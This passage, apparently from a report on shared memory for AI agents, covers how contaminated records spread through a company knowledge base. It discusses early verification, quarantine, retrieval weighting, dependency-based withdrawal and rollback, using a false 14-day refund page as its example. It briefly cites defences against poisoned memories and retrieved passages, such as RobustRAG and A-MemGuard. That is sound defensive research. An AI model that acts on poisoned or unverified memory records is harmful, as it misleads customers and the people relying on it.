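|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 27 | 40 |
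| 15 | 20 | 33 | 40 |
| 45 | 7 | 20 | 47 |

Verified records help more when they are added early, because they change a small store more than a large one. If 9 of 10 records are false, adding 15 true ones lowers the false share from 90 to 36 percent. If 150 of 160 are false, adding 15 true ones lowers it only from 94 to 86 percent. Early records also influence everything the agent writes afterwards.

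The percentages in the table are less precise than they look, since each comes from only 15 runs. The difference between 20 and 47 percent is the difference between three runs and seven. The researchers accidentally ran the 15-record test twice, and two of the three rates differed by one run between the two tests.

A later test with 44 new topics and 220 runs per schedule ranked the schedules in the same order but showed a smaller advantage for early verification. With 45 verified records, the final false share averaged 59 percent of its maximum when the records came at the start, 67 percent when they came at even intervals and 77 percent when they came at the end. Many stores therefore became contaminated even after early verification.

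Reviewers should check the first pages on a new subject before agents restate them. At the shop, a reviewer could have compared one page with the terms of sale on 2 March, but a few weeks later there were five pages to find and correct. Early checks may matter even more with ranked search, because stores using it usually stayed on the side where they started. However, Chen and colleagues tested timing only with random search.

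### Holding records in quarantine

A store can keep a new record out of ordinary searches until the record passes a check. This quarantine lets agents save uncertain findings without presenting them to others as facts.

The simplest version keeps human-checked records apart from agent-written ones. In VerificAgent, a system described by Lin and colleagues, people audit an agent's candidate memories and freeze the ones they accept. The separation also gives an admission check a better set of records to compare new ones with. If the shop's gate compared new records only with human-checked ones, five unverified pages about refunds would not influence it. Chen and colleagues expect that keeping types of memory apart would help in this way, but they didn't test such a design.

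If agents write 200 pages a day and human reviewers can check only 50, the backlog grows by 150 pages a day, and tired reviewers may start to approve pages without reading them. A company could instead require review only for statements that agents act on, such as refund periods and prices, and let other pages through with a label.

A rule that takes less work is to promote a record when a second agent reaches the same answer. This works better the more independent the second agent is of the first. Suppose each agent is wrong 10 percent of the time, and when both are wrong, they give the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time.

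| How the second agent works | False share of promoted records (percent) |
|---|---|
| Its errors are unrelated to the first agent's | 0.7 |
| It errs on half of the questions the first agent got wrong | 3.4 |
| It copies the first agent's record | 10 |

The rule also holds back some correct records. In the first row, 9 percent of all records are correct but stay in quarantine because the second agent made a mistake. To avoid the result in the last row, the second agent must work from original documents, with no access to the quarantined record or anything derived from it.

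The best evidence for checking records when they are promoted to shared memory comes from the MAPLE-Guard test. That check mattered most in the test, although the guard used an answer key.

A record can be accurate and still unsuitable for its new readers. Lin and colleagues describe Zep Agent Skills, a system that stores procedures agents have learned, along with logs of the runs that support them. When someone publishes a procedure to another part of the system, the receiving side decides separately whether to admit it. The logs show why an agent learned the procedure, but not whether the new users should be allowed to run it.

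Quarantined records can also expire. If nobody confirms the ticket agent's page within 30 days, the store deletes it. Chen and colleagues argue that only forgetting and verified information from outside remain effective interventions as a store grows, but they tested only stores that never delete anything.

Expiry may not remove a claim from a contamination loop, because each copy gets a new expiry date. If an agent restates the 14-day figure on day 29, the new page lasts until day 59, and another agent can restate it before then. The store could prevent this by giving each copy its parent's expiry date, if it knows which record the parent is. Expiry also deletes correct records that nobody had time to confirm.

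Another safeguard is to keep original documents where agents can read but not change them, as in Karpathy's wiki. The originals can then be used to check or rewrite a page. But this doesn't ensure that agents read them, as the *RAG Collapse* simulations with search showed. A search could reserve some of its results for originals, for example three of every eight, although none of these studies tested that.

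### Weighting and excluding records at retrieval

A company can also leave a doubtful record in the knowledge base and change how the search treats it. This is easy to reverse, and it keeps the record available for questions about the past. If a customer asks why the shop refused a refund in March, an employee needs to see the page that gave the refund window as 14 days.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, give each record one of four states and adjust its search score accordingly. For questions about the present, the adjustments are:

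- active: +0.12
- needs verification (it depends on something that has changed): +0.04
- historical only: −0.10
- superseded (newer evidence has replaced it): −0.22

Suppose the 14-day page matches a query at 0.82 and a correct page matches at 0.75, ignoring the other parts of the score. Once the 14-day page is marked superseded, its score falls to 0.60 and the correct page's score rises to 0.87, so the correct page ranks first. For questions about the past, the search instead favours historical and superseded records.

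Ranking a record lower doesn't keep it out of the search results when there are few other records to return. In the PACMI tests, each case had seven records, three of them outdated or in doubt, and the search returned five. At least one of the three therefore reached the model every time, though with a label showing its state. Excluding such records avoids this problem, but if the exclusion was a mistake, the agent may have nothing to read.

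Other methods compare the retrieved records with one another. According to Lin and colleagues, RobustRAG has a model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers, which guarantees a minimum quality as long as the number of corrupted passages stays below a limit. A-MemGuard compares the reasoning that related memories lead to and treats disagreement as a warning. Both are defences against attackers, but a contamination loop could fill the search results with copies of the same error, which would exceed RobustRAG's limit and leave A-MemGuard with little disagreement to detect.

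Storing a probability with each answer might help, but only if the store recognises copies. Chen and colleagues discuss a design by Liao and colleagues that keeps competing answers side by side and updates their probabilities with a "noisy-OR" rule. In its basic form, the rule combines n pieces of evidence, each of strength q, into a probability of

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

One record of strength 0.5 gives the 14-day answer a probability of 50 percent. Five such records raise it to 97 percent, even if four are copies of the first. Chen and colleagues leave open whether a growing false majority would mislead the full system in this way.

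### Withdrawing a record and what depends on it

Once the ticket agent's page is found to be wrong, the shop has to decide what to do with the pages that relied on it. If the shop deletes only the ticket agent's page, the error stays in the customer guide, but deleting every page that mentions 14 days would also remove correct statements about sale items.

Computer scientists worked on this problem long before language models. In a truth maintenance system, which Doyle described in 1979, each belief is stored with its justifications. When a justification fails, the system withdraws any belief left without one. De Kleer's 1986 version labels each belief with the sets of assumptions that support it, so it can work out what follows from different assumptions without starting again.

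Suppose the terms of sale allow 14 days for sale items and 30 days for everything else, and the store holds four records:

| Record | Supported by | After withdrawing 1 | After withdrawing 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ticket agent's page: "All refunds within 14 days" | Accepted as an original | Withdrawn | Withdrawn |
| 2. Terms of sale | Accepted as an original | Stays | Withdrawn |
| 3. Sale page: "Return sale items within 14 days" | 1 alone, or 2 alone | Stays | Withdrawn |
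| 4. Customer guide: "You have 14 days to return any item" | 1 | Withdrawn | Withdrawn |

When the shop withdraws record 1, the guide (record 4) loses its only support and is withdrawn too. The sale page (record 3) stays because the terms of sale (record 2) also support it. If the shop later replaces the terms of sale and withdraws record 2, the sale page loses its last support and is also withdrawn. In de Kleer's notation, the label of record 3 is {1}, {2} and the label of record 4 is {1}.

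The system must not keep records whose only support is each other. If the customer guide cites a chat agent's note and the note cites the guide, each still seems supported after record 1 is withdrawn. To avoid this, the system can start from the originals it still accepts, mark the records they support, then mark the records those support, and so on. Neither the guide nor the note gets marked, so the system withdraws both.

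This requires storing both a list of the record's parents and whether each parent was enough by itself to support the record or all of them were needed. For example, a decision to refuse a refund depends on both the refund period and the purchase date, so it is no longer supported if either is wrong.

### Tests of withdrawal in agents' memories

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested withdrawal in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, using agents that publish software and other items. An item passes verification only if everything it depends on passes, including the cryptographic key that signs it. An agent that remembers that an item passed can skip the check next time. But if someone later revokes the key, the announcement names only the key, so the agent may not connect it with the item.

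In long simulated conversations, an agent with an ordinary memory of facts published 62 percent of the items that had become invalid because something they depended on had failed. Every record it relied on had been true when written. When the agent could access its whole memory at once, it still published 25 percent of the invalid items.

The researchers' system, Tether, saves each verdict with the exact versions it depends on. Each time the agent reads a verdict, Tether follows these links through the entire store. If any link leads to a failure, Tether shows the verdict as unsettled, and the agent can check again. With Tether, the agent published 0.3 percent of the invalid items and used 37 percent fewer checks than an agent that verified everything. Discarding every stored verdict after any failure was just as safe but required 32 percent more checks than Tether.

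These results depend on Tether having the right links. When a user stated the dependencies in the same conversation as the verdict, Tether recorded 99.8 percent of them. When the dependencies came up in separate conversations, the agent published between 9.4 and 22.1 percent of the invalid items. A company wiki is probably closer to the second case, because people and agents often leave out their sources.

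PACMI also passes changes along dependency links, but its test provides weaker evidence. Without this step, wrong answers rose from 3 to 11 out of 300, which was not statistically significant. The researchers also supplied the links, so the test doesn't show whether an agent could have found them.

### Problems after a withdrawal

Telling an agent to disregard a record does not remove it. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) contrasts a logical system, which deletes the withdrawn premise and works out the consequences again, with a language model, which usually still has the premise in its conversation and has to avoid using it. It is safer to start a new session that never retrieves the record.

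Replacing a withdrawn page can also introduce new errors. *MemShift* (2026) notes that software build systems and databases benefit from discarding outdated results because rebuilding from the same inputs always produces the same output. But a language model rewriting the customer guide may produce different text with a different mistake, so the new guide should go through the same admission check as any other record.

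Some effects of contamination can remain even after a thorough clean-up. Lin and colleagues describe a study by Shang and colleagues in which an agent developed new skills from a set that included harmful ones. Removing only the harmful originals recovered little of the lost performance. Also removing everything derived from them recovered more, but not all of it.

Withdrawing records too broadly destroys good ones. Lin and colleagues also report on LinEra, a system that deletes a source along with every memory whose writer could see it. When the writer summarised whole conversations, deleting 1 percent of the conversation turns erased 73.0 percent of the derived memories, and the answer score fell from 27.8 to 13.8 out of 100. When the writer saw only four turns at a time, the same deletion erased 3.8 percent, and the score fell from 31.8 to 30.7. This broad rule makes sense for privacy,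 because any of those memories might contain the deleted information. To correct an error, a company needs to withdraw only the records that depend on it, so it helps to record narrow, specific sources.

If a store has no dependency links, the company can restore a snapshot from before the error. Ding and colleagues call rollback "the rarest capability" in the systems they surveyed. Rollback is simple, but it discards unaffected records too. If the error entered on 2 March, someone noticed it on 20 March, and agents wrote 40 records a day, a rollback would discard about 720 records, of which perhaps only a dozen were affected. It can also bring back information that someone had deleted for good reason, unless the system reapplies those deletions.

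Lin and colleagues describe a more selective method that traces which memories led to which actions, keeps whatever has independent support, and redoes only the affected steps. It recovered better and with less work, but some faults came back.

Neither method can undo what agents have already done outside the knowledge base. Withdrawing the 14-day page doesn't pay back the customer whose refund the chat agent refused. The shop would have to use its search log to find the conversations in which an agent retrieved the page or one of its copies, and then contact the customers involved.
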